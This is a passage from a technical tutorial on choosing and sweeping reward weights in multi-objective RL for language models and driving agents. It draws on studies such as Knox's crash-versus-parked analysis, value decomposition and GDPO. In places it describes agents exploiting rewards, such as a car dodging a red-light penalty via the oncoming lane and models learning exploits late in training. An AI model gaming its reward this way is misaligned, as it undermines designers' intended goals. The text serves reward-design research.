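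They also found a strong interaction between weights in a simpler simulation, where the priorities were to avoid walls, then avoid lawns, then keep the path short. With a wall weight of 30 and a lawn weight of 3, the path was safe in all 200 trials. With the same wall weight and a lawn weight of 10, it went into a wall in 189 of them. Only 5 of the 20 combinations they tried avoided every collision. A wall weight that is high enough in one sweep may therefore be far too low after someone raises another weight.

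The best weight can vary between tasks. In Jia and How's delivery simulation, a long route could cross much more lawn than a short one, so the lawn penalty was larger relative to the penalty for kerbs and other obstacles. With weighted sums tuned on seven routes, the robot drove over an average of 6.3 to 6.8 metres of lawn per trip, compared with 2.6 metres when Jia and How enforced the order of priorities directly. Plotting a sweep's results separately for easy and hard tasks, or long and short ones, helps because an average over all of them can look flat when the effects point in opposite directions.

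### Covering many weights with fewer runs

The simplest way to save money is to stop the runs early, but short runs can miss exploits that the model discovers late. In *Steering RL Training*, the model took 80 to 100 updates out of 200 to discover the exploit, so a sweep with 50 updates per run would have missed it at every weight. Short runs are better suited to finding weights at which the model fails to learn at all. The designer can then run full-length training with the default weights and the most extreme weights that still allow learning. Smaller models are also cheaper, but they may miss exploits that a more capable model would find.

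A weight-conditioned policy covers a range of weights in one training run. For each prompt, the training program draws weights at random, gives them to the model as an extra input, and uses them to calculate the reward. With GRPO, all the outputs in a group need the same weights, since otherwise their advantages would be based on scores from different rewards. After training, the designer can change the input weights and see how the behaviour changes without retraining.

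Training a single model that takes the weights as input gives a smooth, detailed curve, but every point on it comes from the same model and seed. An exploit that the model learns at one extreme may spread to weights at which a separately trained model would never have found it. The model may also partly ignore the weights it is given, which would make the behaviour look less sensitive to them than it is. Training a few separate models at fixed weights would reveal both problems.

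Interpolation starts from separately trained models. In *Rewarded Soups* (2023), Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one model on different rewards, then averaged the copies' parameters in various proportions. The averaged models achieved a range of trade-offs close to those from training on weighted sums, with a small fraction of the compute. *Conditional Language Policy* (2024), from researchers at Google, extends the idea by training one model on many weightings at once so that its behaviour can be adjusted afterwards. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi et al., 2024) leaves the parameters alone and combines the separate models' predictions for each word during generation.

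The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty explains why combining predictions can work. Suppose $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the best policies for rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$, with the same starting model $\pi_0$ and the same $\beta$. Raise their probabilities to the powers $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ and multiply:

$$\pi_1(y)^{\lambda}\,\pi_2(y)^{1-\lambda} \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\, e^{\left(\lambda R_1(y) + (1-\lambda) R_2(y)\right)/\beta}$$

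After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, this formula gives exactly the best policy for the weighted reward $\lambda R_1 + (1-\lambda)R_2$, so two training runs would be enough to cover every weighting in between. The result applies to the probabilities of whole responses from fully optimized models. Combining predictions word by word is an approximation, and averaging parameters is a rougher one. GRPO also rescales rewards, which moves real training further from the formula.

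The choice of endpoints also matters. A model trained only for brevity may answer every question with a single word, and mixing it with a good model won't necessarily show how a model trained with a moderate brevity reward would behave. Since $R_1$ and $R_2$ can themselves be weighted sums, the designer can instead use two sensible mixtures of rewards as endpoints.

Interpolation can't reach weights that don't lie between the endpoints. In the two-answer example, a designer might train one model with weights of 1.2 for brevity and 0.6 for approval, and another with those weights swapped. Both models give the correct answer. Halfway between them, both weights are 0.9 and $0.5b + 0.4a$ is 0.81, so the correct answer still wins. The failure occurs when both weights are 1.2. No mixture of these two models corresponds to that setting, so the designer would have to train a model there to find the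 failure.

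## Finding the dominant component without retraining for every weight

A designer can find the failure in the two-answer example without training a model, by totaling each answer's component scores with both weights at 1.2 and seeing that the wrong answer scores higher. Calculations like this need only a reward formula, some stored outputs or one trained agent. They can't replace every run in a sweep, but they can help the designer decide which runs are worth doing.

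### Checking the formula before training

A designer can score imaginary behaviour before training anything. Knox and colleagues did this with rewards from published research on self-driving cars. They compared a drive in which the car does well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked, and assumed that everyone involved would prefer the car to stay parked. They could calculate the total reward for both drives in nine of the ten papers they studied closely, and in seven of those nine the crash scored higher.

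The reward published with the driving simulator CARLA shows how this can happen. It gives 1 point per metre of progress but subtracts only 0.00002 points for a collision that destroys the car. On a one-kilometre route, a drive that crashes halfway earns about 501 points, and staying parked earns 0. The collision weight would have to be about 25 million times larger before parking scored higher.

One of the seven rewards came from a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say shouldn't have to meet real-world safety standards. Excluding it leaves six failures out of eight. All nine formulas reward a completed trip more than a crash, so a car that could reliably avoid crashing would still earn more by doing so. The formulas go wrong when the car has to decide whether a risky drive is worth starting.

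The second test measures how much risk a formula accepts. It adds a drive that reaches the destination, then finds the crash probability at which setting off and staying parked have the same expected reward. Let $G$ be the total reward for a drive and $p$ the probability of success. The two options tie when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Solving for $p$ gives

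$$p = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

Setting off scores higher whenever the crash probability is below $1-p$. At exactly $1-p$, where the scores tie, the car completes $p/(1-p)$ trips for every crash. The crashed trip covers half the route, so on a route of length $L$ the car travels $\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right)L$ per crash.

One of the nine rewards, for crossing an intersection, is simple enough to work through. The car loses 0.01 every 0.2 seconds, gains 1 for getting across and loses 10 for a collision. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing is 20 metres long and takes 4 seconds, and that a parked car waits until the 20-second time limit. Write $c$ for the collision penalty. A successful crossing then earns 0.8, staying parked earns −1, and a crash halfway earns $-0.1 - c$, which gives

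$$p = \frac{c - 0.9}{c + 0.9}$$

| Collision penalty $c$ | Crash probability at the tie | Distance per crash at the tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 10 m |
| 10 (published) | 16.5% | 110 m |
| 100 | 1.8% | 1.1 km |
| 1,000 | 0.18% | 11 km |

If the crash penalty $c$ is below 0.9, even a certain crash scores higher than staying parked, because the crash ends the time penalty early. Above 0.9, the distance is $c/90$ kilometres. A designer who wanted no more than one crash per 100,000 kilometres would need a crash penalty of 9 million. Removing the time penalty would raise the published reward's distance only from 110 to 210 metres.

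Knox and colleagues compared these distances with estimates for human drivers. None of the nine rewards required the car to be safer than a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would favour setting off in a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as such a driver. That reward ties at about one kilometre per crash. (The paper prints a crash return of −515.71 for it, but the stated formula gives about −2,342, which is the value that matches the published tie.)

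These distances are rough. Knox and colleagues assumed a one-kilometre route when a paper gave too little information, and they ignored discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. But the gap is so large that better assumptions are unlikely to close it.

A more serious objection is that a huge collision penalty may teach an unskilled agent never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. The designer also needs a source for the acceptable crash rate, but *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that existing safety standards, including ISO 26262, don't define safety in a form that reward designers can use.

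Some newer rewards handle collisions outside the sum. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in 3.2-second segments. If the car collides or goes more than half a metre off the drivable area, a score of −5 replaces the segment's whole reward, so progress within the segment can't offset it. But rewards from earlier segments still count, so a designer would need to add up the rewards over a whole drive to apply the parked-car test.

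### From two drives to many

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extend this kind of comparison to any number of drives. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well a reward's ranking of trajectories agrees with a person's ranking. A trajectory is a complete record of what an agent did and what happened. If there are no ties, the coefficient is

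$$\frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Most people would rank success above parking and parking above a crash. The CARLA reward reverses the last two, so it agrees on two pairs out of three and gets a coefficient of 0.33. The intersection reward gets a perfect 1, although it scores driving with a crash every 110 metres no lower than parking. The coefficient can detect this problem because it also works with gambles. Suppose the designer adds the option of setting off with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a crash, which on a 20-metre crossing means a crash about every 20 kilometres. A cautious person would rather stay parked, but the reward gives the gamble 0.79 and parking −1, so the coefficient falls to 0.67.

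The method also works without human rankings. A designer can rank the same trajectories under two sets of weights and calculate the coefficient between the rankings. If it is 1, both sets of weights put the trajectories in the same order, and training with the new weights is less likely to be informative.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who chose between rewards for a small simulated task. Access to the coefficient raised their rate of choosing rewards that trained good agents by 41%, compared with seeing only the reward functions. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a few people and one task.

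The coefficient depends heavily on which trajectories the designer ranks. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses trajectories that agents produced during training to compare learned rewards with the real ones. One method's rewards scored 0.88 on a running task but only 0.35 on a task where a simulated humanoid had to stand up. A high coefficient is most useful if the ranked trajectories include the bad behaviours the designer is worried about.

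Tests on the formula can therefore rule out some weights before a sweep begins. They can't show that the remaining weights are safe, because the agent may learn a behavior that nobody thought to test.

### Rescoring stored outputs

Once a model exists, the designer can rescore its real outputs under different weights. If the training log contains raw component scores, this only requires multiplying them by the new weights and adding the results. The designer can repeat this for thousands of weight settings, find the highest-scoring output for each prompt at each setting, and evaluate those outputs on the outside measure. If that measure requires human judges, they only need to assess outputs that score highest at some setting.

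Rescoring also shows which prompts a weight change affects. If a higher brevity weight changes the winning response on 3% of prompts, and most of those are medical questions, the designer can add more medical questions to the evaluation.

The scores have to go through the same steps as in training, because unequal scales can determine which outputs win. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) warns of the same problem with reward models that steer text generation. A designer who plans to train with GDPO should therefore normalize each component within its group before rescoring.

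Choosing the highest-scoring of eight stored outputs is also weak optimization compared with hundreds of training updates. If a bad output scores highest at some weight, training at that weight will probably make such outputs more common. But even if a good output scores highest, further training may still produce a worse one with a higher score.

### Estimating a slope from samples

To estimate the covariance slope derived earlier, the designer calculates the covariance between the outside measure $T$ and component $i$ for each prompt, averages over all $M$ prompts, and divides by the KL coefficient:

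$$\hat{s}_i = \frac{1}{\beta M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\widehat{\mathrm{Cov}}_m(T, r_i)$$

With $n$ outputs for a prompt, the covariance should have $n-1$ in its denominator, because dividing by $n$ makes it too small on average, by one eighth when there are eight outputs.

Suppose the designer has eight outputs for each of 200 prompts, the average covariance between brevity and the outside measure is −0.02, and its standard deviation across prompts is 0.1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the slope is −0.2, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.34 to −0.06. So raising the brevity weight by 0.1 should lower the outside measure by 0.006 to 0.034. A sweep would need many seeds to detect such a small effect.

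The interval covers only sampling error. The formula assumes that the current model is the best policy for its weights under the KL penalty, which is rarely exactly true. GRPO's normalization makes the size of the slope even less reliable. The sign is more reliable, so a designer can use it to choose which weights to vary first in a sweep.

### Reweighting samples to a nearby policy

For larger changes, the designer can use the exact formula for the best policy instead of its slope. If a component's weight goes up by $\delta$, each stored output gets a sample weight of

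$$v_j = e^{\delta r_j/\beta}$$

The weighted average of the outside measure then estimates its average under the new policy. If there are several prompts, the designer calculates the weighted average separately for each one and then averages the results.

Training algorithms also use reweighting. As Hu and colleagues explain, GRPO generates outputs with a slightly older copy of the model. It multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's probabilities under the new and old models. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio beyond a narrow range around 1, so the algorithm doesn't make large changes based on old samples.

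A diagnostic calculation needs a similar safeguard. The usual one is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j v_j\right)^2}{\sum_j v_j^2}$$

If all the sample weights are equal, this is the number of outputs. If one output has nearly all the weight, it is close to 1, and the estimate depends almost entirely on that output.

In the earlier example, one response in a thousand exploits a component, and raising that component's weight by 1 with $\beta = 0.1$ makes 96% of responses exploits. The true outside measure falls from almost 1 to 0.04. The designer wants to predict this drop from 500 stored responses.

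| Exploits in the store | Estimated outside measure | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 500 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 1.05 |

When the store contains one exploit, the estimate is close to the truth, but the effective sample size is low because the estimate depends on that one response. About 61% of the time with 500 responses, the store contains no exploits, and the estimate is completely wrong even though the effective sample size is perfect. The effective sample size measures how evenly the weight is spread over the stored outputs, so it can't detect that an important one is missing.

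The designer can still work out how large a weight change the store supports. If 500 responses contain no exploits, then with 95% confidence the true rate is below about 0.6%. Assuming that exploits score at most 1 and everything else scores 0, raising the weight by 0.22 could bring their share to at most about 5%. For larger increases, the store is weak evidence that exploits would stay rare. Collecting ten times as many responses, again with no exploits, would raise this limit only to about 0.45.

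The problem is worse on long tasks because a trajectory's sample weight is the product of the probability ratios at every step. If a new policy makes each of 200 actions 5% more likely, the trajectory's sample weight is about 17,000. A few trajectories then determine the estimate.

The designer can use stored outputs in place of sweep runs that make only small changes to the current weights. Larger changes require a model that has had the chance to learn new behavior. For example, reweighting records of human drivers could not have predicted the cars that blocked a highway on-ramp.

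### Separating an agent's predictions by component

Many reinforcement learning agents learn a Q-function, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, which predicts the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$. The agent usually learns a single Q-function for the combined reward, so a designer can see that the predicted return is high but not which components it comes from. Value decomposition learns a separate prediction $Q_i$ for each component.

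The separate predictions add up because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i w_i r_{i,t}\right] = \sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_{i,t}\right] = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^\pi(s,a)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and both expectations start from state $s$ and action $a$. MacGlashan and colleagues show how to add this to algorithms that train a policy alongside a Q-function. The Q-network has one output per component, and each output learns only from that component's rewards. The algorithm then uses the weighted sum of the outputs to improve the policy as usual.

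To find out which components matter, they define *influence* as how far the agent's preferred action moves when a component is removed. Ideally, they would compare the best policy for the full reward with the best policy for the reward without that component, but that would require retraining for every component. Instead, they approximate this comparison with a single step of policy improvement, using the Q-functions the agent already has.

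A numerical version of their three-component illustration shows the same pattern. Suppose a car chooses a steering action $a$ between −1 and 1, and all the weights are 1. The first component mildly favours steering right, with $Q_1 = -(a-1)^2$. The second strongly favours going straight, with $Q_2 = -9a^2$. The third is worth 100 whatever the car does. The combined value is highest at $a = 0.1$.

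| Component | Value at $a = 0.1$ | Best action without it | Change in action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: steer right | −0.81 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2: go straight | −0.09 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3: constant | 100 | 0.1 | 0 |

The third component supplies nearly all the value but doesn't affect the choice, because the car gets that value whichever action it takes. The second component is the main reason for the choice, even though it adds almost nothing to the total at the chosen action.

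Influence measures the effect of removing a component, which can be very different from the effect of changing its weight. In this example, halving the second weight moves the best action only from 0.1 to 0.18. So a designer who finds a component with high influence should still test several weights between zero and the current one.

For speed, MacGlashan and colleagues don't search for the new best action. They measure how much the slope of the Q-function changes when the component is removed. Since the full Q-function is a sum, this works out as

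$$I_i = \lambda\,\lVert w_i \nabla_a Q_i(s,a)\rVert$$

where $\lambda$ is a step size. They usually divide by the total for all components to get fractional influence. At $a = 0.3$, the first two components have fractional influences of 21% and 79%, which puts them in the right order. At the peak, $a = 0.1$, their slopes are 1.8 and −1.8, so each gets 50%, even though removing the second moves the action nine times as far.

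At a peak of the combined reward, the components' weighted slopes cancel, so no component can have more than half the fractional influence. Real policies are seldom exactly at a peak and often choose actions at the edge of the allowed range, where the slopes needn't cancel. Still, when two components have similar influence, it is worth directly calculating how the best action changes.

### Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker

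MacGlashan and colleagues tracked the influence of reward components over ten training runs on the lunar lander. The penalty for crashing had a large influence at first, which then declined, while the reward for landing had little influence early in training. The rewards for position, angle and velocity remained influential throughout. These are *shaping rewards*, extra rewards that guide an agent toward its goal. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that the agent may rely on them too much. Several other components never had much influence. A designer planning a sweep could leave those components until last, or try removing them all in one run.

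The separate predictions also revealed a fault that a weight sweep would have been a poor way to find, because it had nothing to do with the weights. After touchdown, the simulator waits many steps before giving the landing reward. The agent's inputs didn't change during this wait, so it couldn't tell how close the reward was. MacGlashan and colleagues added an input that tracked how long the lander had been still. Over the last 25 steps of successful landings, the correlation between predicted and actual landing returns rose from 0.52 to almost 1.

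Their other example is a two-legged robot that has to walk over obstacles and pits. Early in training, the penalty for falling had more influence than the reward for moving forward, and many agents stood still. An untrained robot is much more likely to fall than to walk, so it learns to avoid falling before it learns that walking forward is rewarded.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested this explanation by varying the weight on the falling penalty during training, as the influence plot suggested. They started the weight at 0.01 and raised it to almost 1 over about a million steps. Across ten runs, these agents made significantly more forward progress in the first 200,000 steps than agents trained with a constant weight of 1. Agents eventually learned good policies with the original weights too, so the penalty slowed learning but didn't prevent it.

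Influence can also explain individual moments that an average over the whole run would hide. In one run, forward progress dominated a trained robot's decisions except at two points. At the first, the robot was about to fall into a pit, and the falling penalty dominated until the robot recovered. After the second, the robot was stuck at an obstacle and stood still to avoid falling.

### The cost of separate predictions

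Learning several predictions is harder than learning one, so MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether decomposition made agents worse by comparing it with soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm they had modified, on eight simulated control tasks. A simple version of decomposition did significantly worse than SAC. They then changed how the algorithm limits overestimated values and added CAGrad, a method that reduces conflicts between the components' updates. The improved version slightly outperformed SAC overall, though its results varied more.

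Without CAGrad, the algorithm did badly on a task with a four-legged robot called Ant. Early failures were rare in that task, and each one caused large prediction errors that destabilized learning. CAGrad fixed this but slowed training. On the Bipedal Walker task, SAC completed 174 training steps per second, decomposition without CAGrad completed 142, and decomposition with it completed 26. At that speed, one decomposed run takes nearly as long as the seven ordinary runs needed to vary three weights one at a time. MacGlashan and colleagues note that a different solver might make CAGrad faster.

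Decomposition also can't show what the agent would learn under new weights. A designer can reweight the sum to see which action now has the highest value, but each $Q_i$ still assumes that the agent will follow its old policy afterwards. If a car usually brakes late and the designer raises the weight on comfort, the new sum may favour braking early at this junction but still include the discomfort of braking late at every junction after it. If the predictions are accurate, always choosing the new best action does at least as well under the new weights as the old policy did, but retraining might do much better or find an exploit.

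The predictions are also only the agent's estimates. Language models trained with GRPO don't have these predictions, because GRPO doesn't learn a Q-function. For those models, the closest substitute is a component's share of the advantage signal.

### Explaining a single choice

Influence is convenient when an action is a continuous quantity such as a steering angle. For a choice between separate actions, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, use a simpler method. To explain why an agent prefers action $a_1$ to action $a_2$, they subtract the component values:

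$$\Delta_i = Q_i(s,a_1) - Q_i(s,a_2)$$

They call the list of differences a *reward difference explanation*. If the components have weights, each difference should be multiplied by its weight.

Suppose a lander prefers firing its main engine to doing nothing. Firing scores 4 higher on velocity, 3 higher on distance to the pad and 1 higher on avoiding a crash, but 3 lower on fuel and 2 lower on angle. The advantages add up to 8 and the disadvantages to 5.

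A *minimal sufficient explanation* is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the set is velocity and distance, which together are worth 7. Crash avoidance isn't needed, so the lander would still fire the engine if the crash-avoidance weight fell to zero. But cutting the velocity weight by more than three quarters would reverse the choice, assuming the agent's later behaviour stayed the same. The explanation therefore gives a rough switching point for one decision without any training.

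Juozapaitis and colleagues applied this to trained lunar landers and found that shaping rewards governed almost every decision. Near the ground, where the researchers expected avoiding a crash to matter most, the explanation consisted of velocity and distance to the pad. MacGlashan and colleagues later found a similar result using a different algorithm and measure. The agents in both studies learned to land, so this dominance did not obviously harm the landings.

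These explanations are accurate only if the component values are. An earlier method, HRA, learned each component's value as if the agent would pursue that component alone. In a small grid world, an HRA agent stood directly below some treasure and kept walking into a wall. It valued the treasure as if it would collect that next and the gold as if it would go and collect gold, then added the two values, although taking the treasure would have ended the episode. Juozapaitis and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the next action from the combined value and using that action to update every component. They proved that this leads to correct component values when the agent can store a value for every state and action.

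Few researchers have taken up this approach. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts ten works that explain an action by the rewards the agent expects from it.

### Changing the weights after one training run

Agents that take the weights as an input allow a more direct test. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained such agents to drive on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Each simulated car received its own random weights for collisions, leaving the road, red lights, comfort and staying in its lane. Training one model took eight to ten days on a single GPU, so training separate models for even a modest range of weights would have taken months on the same GPU. The paper reports that changing the weights produced the intended variety of driving styles.

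A crash ends the car's run if the collision weight is 0.5 or higher, but not if it is lower, which would complicate a sweep over this weight. Moving from 0.4 to 0.6 changes both the penalty and whether the car can earn more reward after a crash. A sudden change in behaviour near 0.5 might therefore come mostly from runs ending at a crash rather than from the larger penalty.

In tests, Sisask and colleagues set all the weights to their training maximums, and the cars still ran red lights. They inspected 110 violations by one model. About 84% seemed to come from a difference between the training and test simulators in what counted as running a light. In the other 16%, the car went around the stop line by using the oncoming lane, where crossing carried no penalty. Raising the red-light weight further would have given the model an input outside its training range.

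For language models, one option is to let the weights change during a single run and record them. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) adjusts the weights using the gradients of the different objectives. The weight on conciseness quickly fell to about 0.2, and most of what it lost went to accuracy, whose weight kept growing. The paper attributes this to accuracy being harder and needing continual learning. Such a record can show which components the model can still improve on, but not whether any of them makes the outside measure worse.

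Other methods adjust the weights while the model writes, without retraining it. *MATO* (2026) keeps a running score for each preference, then raises the weights of neglected preferences and lowers those of dominant ones. A setting limits how far the weights can move from the user's original values. The method is meant to improve the text, but a designer could also log the adjustments. If MATO lowers the weight on approval in nearly every conversation, approval probably dominates the model's usual responses.

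*REAR* (2026) instead compares a model's behaviour with and without a description of the user's preferences. This separates the reward implied by the model's choices into a part for answering the question and a part for satisfying the user. The designer can then change the balance and rescore a batch of candidate answers. Rescoring could show that the highest-scoring answers get worse as the preference part gains weight, even if nobody has the original reward formula. But the existing model wrote all the candidates, so they won't include an exploit that appears only after further training.

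## Telling wrong weights from wrong or missing components

After the runs, the designer has to decide what to change. If the weights are wrong, changing them is enough, but more reweighting wastes training runs if the reward measures the wrong thing, leaves something out or combines good components badly. The shape of a sweep's results can help distinguish these problems, but each shape has several possible causes.

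| What happens to the results | Likely causes | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| The outside measure recovers at some weight | Misweighting, or one lucky run | Retrain at that weight with new seeds and check that the behaviour changed as expected |
| No weight restores it | A missing component, a bad measure, or components that shouldn't simply add up | Look for outputs with equal component scores but different outside scores |
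| It stays flat | The range is too narrow, normalization cancels the change, or the component is harmless | Calculate the component's share of the signal, then train at zero and at an extreme weight |
| It jumps | The best policy switches, or some runs fall into a trap that others avoid | Repeat the runs on both sides of the jump |
| It worsens whichever weight is raised | Training fails to find good policies, or the original weights were already close to the best | Score every model with every reward in the sweep |
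| One component rises first at every weight | That component is much easier to learn | Make it pay only when the harder component succeeds, and retrain |

### A best weight can still be a bad one

Every sweep has a best weight, so finding one proves little. The designer needs a reference level, such as the starting model's score on the outside measure, to judge whether the best weight performs well.

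A small example loosely based on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model shows why. Suppose an assistant divides one unit of effort among being correct, being brief and admitting uncertainty. Its score on each is the square root of the effort it spends there, and its true value is the sum of the three scores. The proxy rewards only correctness and brevity, with weights $w_c$ and $w_b$. The best policy under the proxy spends $w_c^2/(w_c^2+w_b^2)$ of the effort on correctness, the rest on brevity and none on admitting uncertainty.

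| Correctness weight : brevity weight | Effort on correctness | Effort on brevity | Effort on uncertainty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 : 1 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0 | 1.21 |
| 2 : 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.34 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 1 : 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.34 |
| Starting model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.73 |

The starting model was better than every model in the sweep, even though the sweep peaks at equal weights, as misweighting would predict. The loss here is moderate because the true value uses square roots, which never fall below zero. If it used logarithms instead, it would fall without limit as the effort on admitting uncertainty approached zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an incomplete proxy can make people arbitrarily badly off in this sense, whatever positive weights it uses.

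How the outside measure changes during training is another clue. In their recommendation example, utility rose and then fell whichever two attributes the proxy included. A designer who sees the same rise and fall at every weight should suspect a missing component, although a badly measured one can produce the same curve.

A more direct test is to compare individual outputs. Suppose two answers to the same prompt get identical scores for correctness, brevity and approval, but experts clearly prefer one of them. No weights can rank that answer higher, and neither can any other formula using only those three scores. If there are many such pairs, the reward is failing to measure something, and reading the pairs may show what it is.

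Exact ties are rare when scores are continuous. The designer can instead fit the outside measure to the component scores:

$$T_j = \alpha_m + \sum_i b_i\, r_{i,j} + e_j$$

Here $T_j$ is the outside measure for output $j$, $\alpha_m$ is a constant for its prompt, and $e_j$ is the error, the part of $T_j$ that the components don't explain. If the errors are small and the ratios between the fitted coefficients $b_i$ differ from those between the current effective weights, the weights are probably wrong. If adding a product such as correctness times brevity greatly improves the fit, the components are probably right but a plain sum is the wrong way to combine them. If the errors stay large, a component is missing or badly measured.

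Inconsistent judging also adds to the errors, so the designer should have some outputs judged twice to see how much of the error is noise. The outputs should include some from heavily trained models, because a formula that fits ordinary answers may fail on exploits.

Once the designer has a candidate for the missing component, the obvious test is to add it and retrain. *GDPO*, for example, trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to write programs, first with rewards for passing tests and staying within a length limit, then with a third reward for running without errors. With the GDPO method, the share of programs that crashed or failed to compile on CodeContests problems fell from 13.2% to 2.5%, while the proportion of tests passed hardly changed, from 65.8% to 65.6%.

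Errors became rarer on all four problem sets, but the pass rate also fell on all four, by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points. The new component clearly improved what it measured, but whether the programs became more useful depends on how much a crash matters compared with a wrong output.

### A length weight that hardly mattered

The same researchers tested whether lowering a weight could restore a model's priorities. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on competition maths with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words), each worth 0 or 1. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and tried length weights of 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. They trained with both GRPO and GDPO, which normalizes each of the two rewards separately.

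They then repeated the sweep with a gated reward, which pays out for a component only when another component has reached a threshold. Write $r_e$ for the easier component, $r_h$ for the harder one and $t$ for the threshold. The gated version of the easier component is

$$r_e^{\text{gated}} = r_e \cdot \mathbf{1}[r_h \ge t]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the harder component has reached the threshold and 0 if it hasn't.

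In this case, a short answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct. The table gives results on AIME, a difficult American school maths contest. Each cell shows accuracy, then the percentage of answers over the length limit.

| Reward and method | Length weight 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungated, GRPO | 50.2 / 2.1 | 51.2 / 2.5 | 52.1 / 2.3 | 53.3 / 4.9 |
| Ungated, GDPO | 53.1 / 0.2 | 54.4 / 1.5 | 53.8 / 0.8 | 54.7 / 3.9 |
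| Gated, GRPO | 53.3 / 29.2 | 55.5 / 38.3 | 56.5 / 43.8 | 56.8 / 51.2 |
| Gated, GDPO | 57.7 / 12.3 | 56.0 / 31.9 | 57.7 / 32.1 | 57.7 / 32.8 |

Before this training, 55.4% of the model's answers were correct and 85.6% were over the length limit. With the ungated reward, halving the length weight from 1.0 to 0.5 changed the over-length share by only 0.2 percentage points under GRPO and 0.6 under GDPO. The share rose noticeably only at a weight of 0.25.

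Even that rise was small in absolute terms. AIME has 30 questions a year, and the researchers sampled 16 answers to each. That makes 480 answers, so 0.2% is one answer and 3.9% is about 19. They report one result per setting, so luck could explain most of the differences among the three higher weights.

All eight ungated models were less accurate on AIME than the model they started from. The average over five maths tests hides this loss. Under GDPO with a length weight of 1.0, the average rose from 68.0% to 68.8% because gains on some other tests outweighed the loss on AIME.

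A weight below a quarter, the lowest tested, might have restored AIME accuracy, since accuracy was generally rising as the weight fell. Runs at 0.1, 0.03 and zero would have shown whether it could.

### Why an easy component can override its weight

According to *GDPO*, the weights had little effect because the two rewards differ so much in difficulty. A model can learn to stop before 4,000 tokens far more easily than it can learn to solve harder problems, so at almost any weight it learns to earn the length reward first. To change this, the designer has to make the difference in weight large enough to compensate for the difference in difficulty.

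The way GRPO calculates advantages suggests a more specific mechanism. With a length weight of $w$, there are four possible rewards:

| Answer | Ungated reward | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | $1 + w$ | $1 + w$ |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | $w$ | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

When a question is so hard that all 16 sampled answers are wrong, correctness can't distinguish between them, so if they vary in length, the ungated reward favours the short ones. Training therefore pushes the model to give up sooner on every question it can't yet solve. Lowering the weight doesn't reduce that push under GRPO, because its normalization cancels $w$ here and the advantages are the same at 0.25 as at 1.0. Under GDPO, a lower weight does reduce the push relative to what the model learns from other questions, but the final normalization across the batch partly restores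 it.

When all 16 answers in a group are wrong, the gated reward gives each of them zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The pressure to be brief therefore remains only on questions that the model sometimes gets right. This would explain why gating had much more effect on AIME than on MATH, an easier set of problems. Under GDPO at a weight of 1.0, gating raised the over-length share from 0.2% to 12.3% on AIME and from 0.1% to 1.4% on MATH.

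Gating also raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7% in that comparison, or about 22 more correct answers out of 480. Seven of the eight gated models beat the starting model. This is good evidence that the designer chose reasonable components but was wrong to add them together.

*GDPO* also reports that gating made the effect of the weight more predictable. This fits the GRPO runs, where the over-length share on AIME rose with each reduction in the length weight, from 29.2% to 51.2%. Under GDPO, the share rose from 12.3% to 31.9% at the first reduction and then barely changed. Lowering the weight also did not improve accuracy on AIME, so a designer using GDPO would probably keep the length weight at 1.0.

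The gain has a drawback, since 12.3% of answers ran past 4,000 tokens. The tests allowed up to 32,000 tokens, so long answers still counted if they were correct. If a product cut off every answer at 4,000 tokens, users would get nothing useful from the longer ones.

An easy component that rises first isn't always a problem. In the runs with a smaller DeepSeek model described earlier, correctness recovered from its initial drop and kept improving under GDPO, but under GRPO it began to decline again after about 400 steps. A designer who looked only at the first 100 steps would have seen the same warning in both runs.

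### A search agent that scored higher and answered worse

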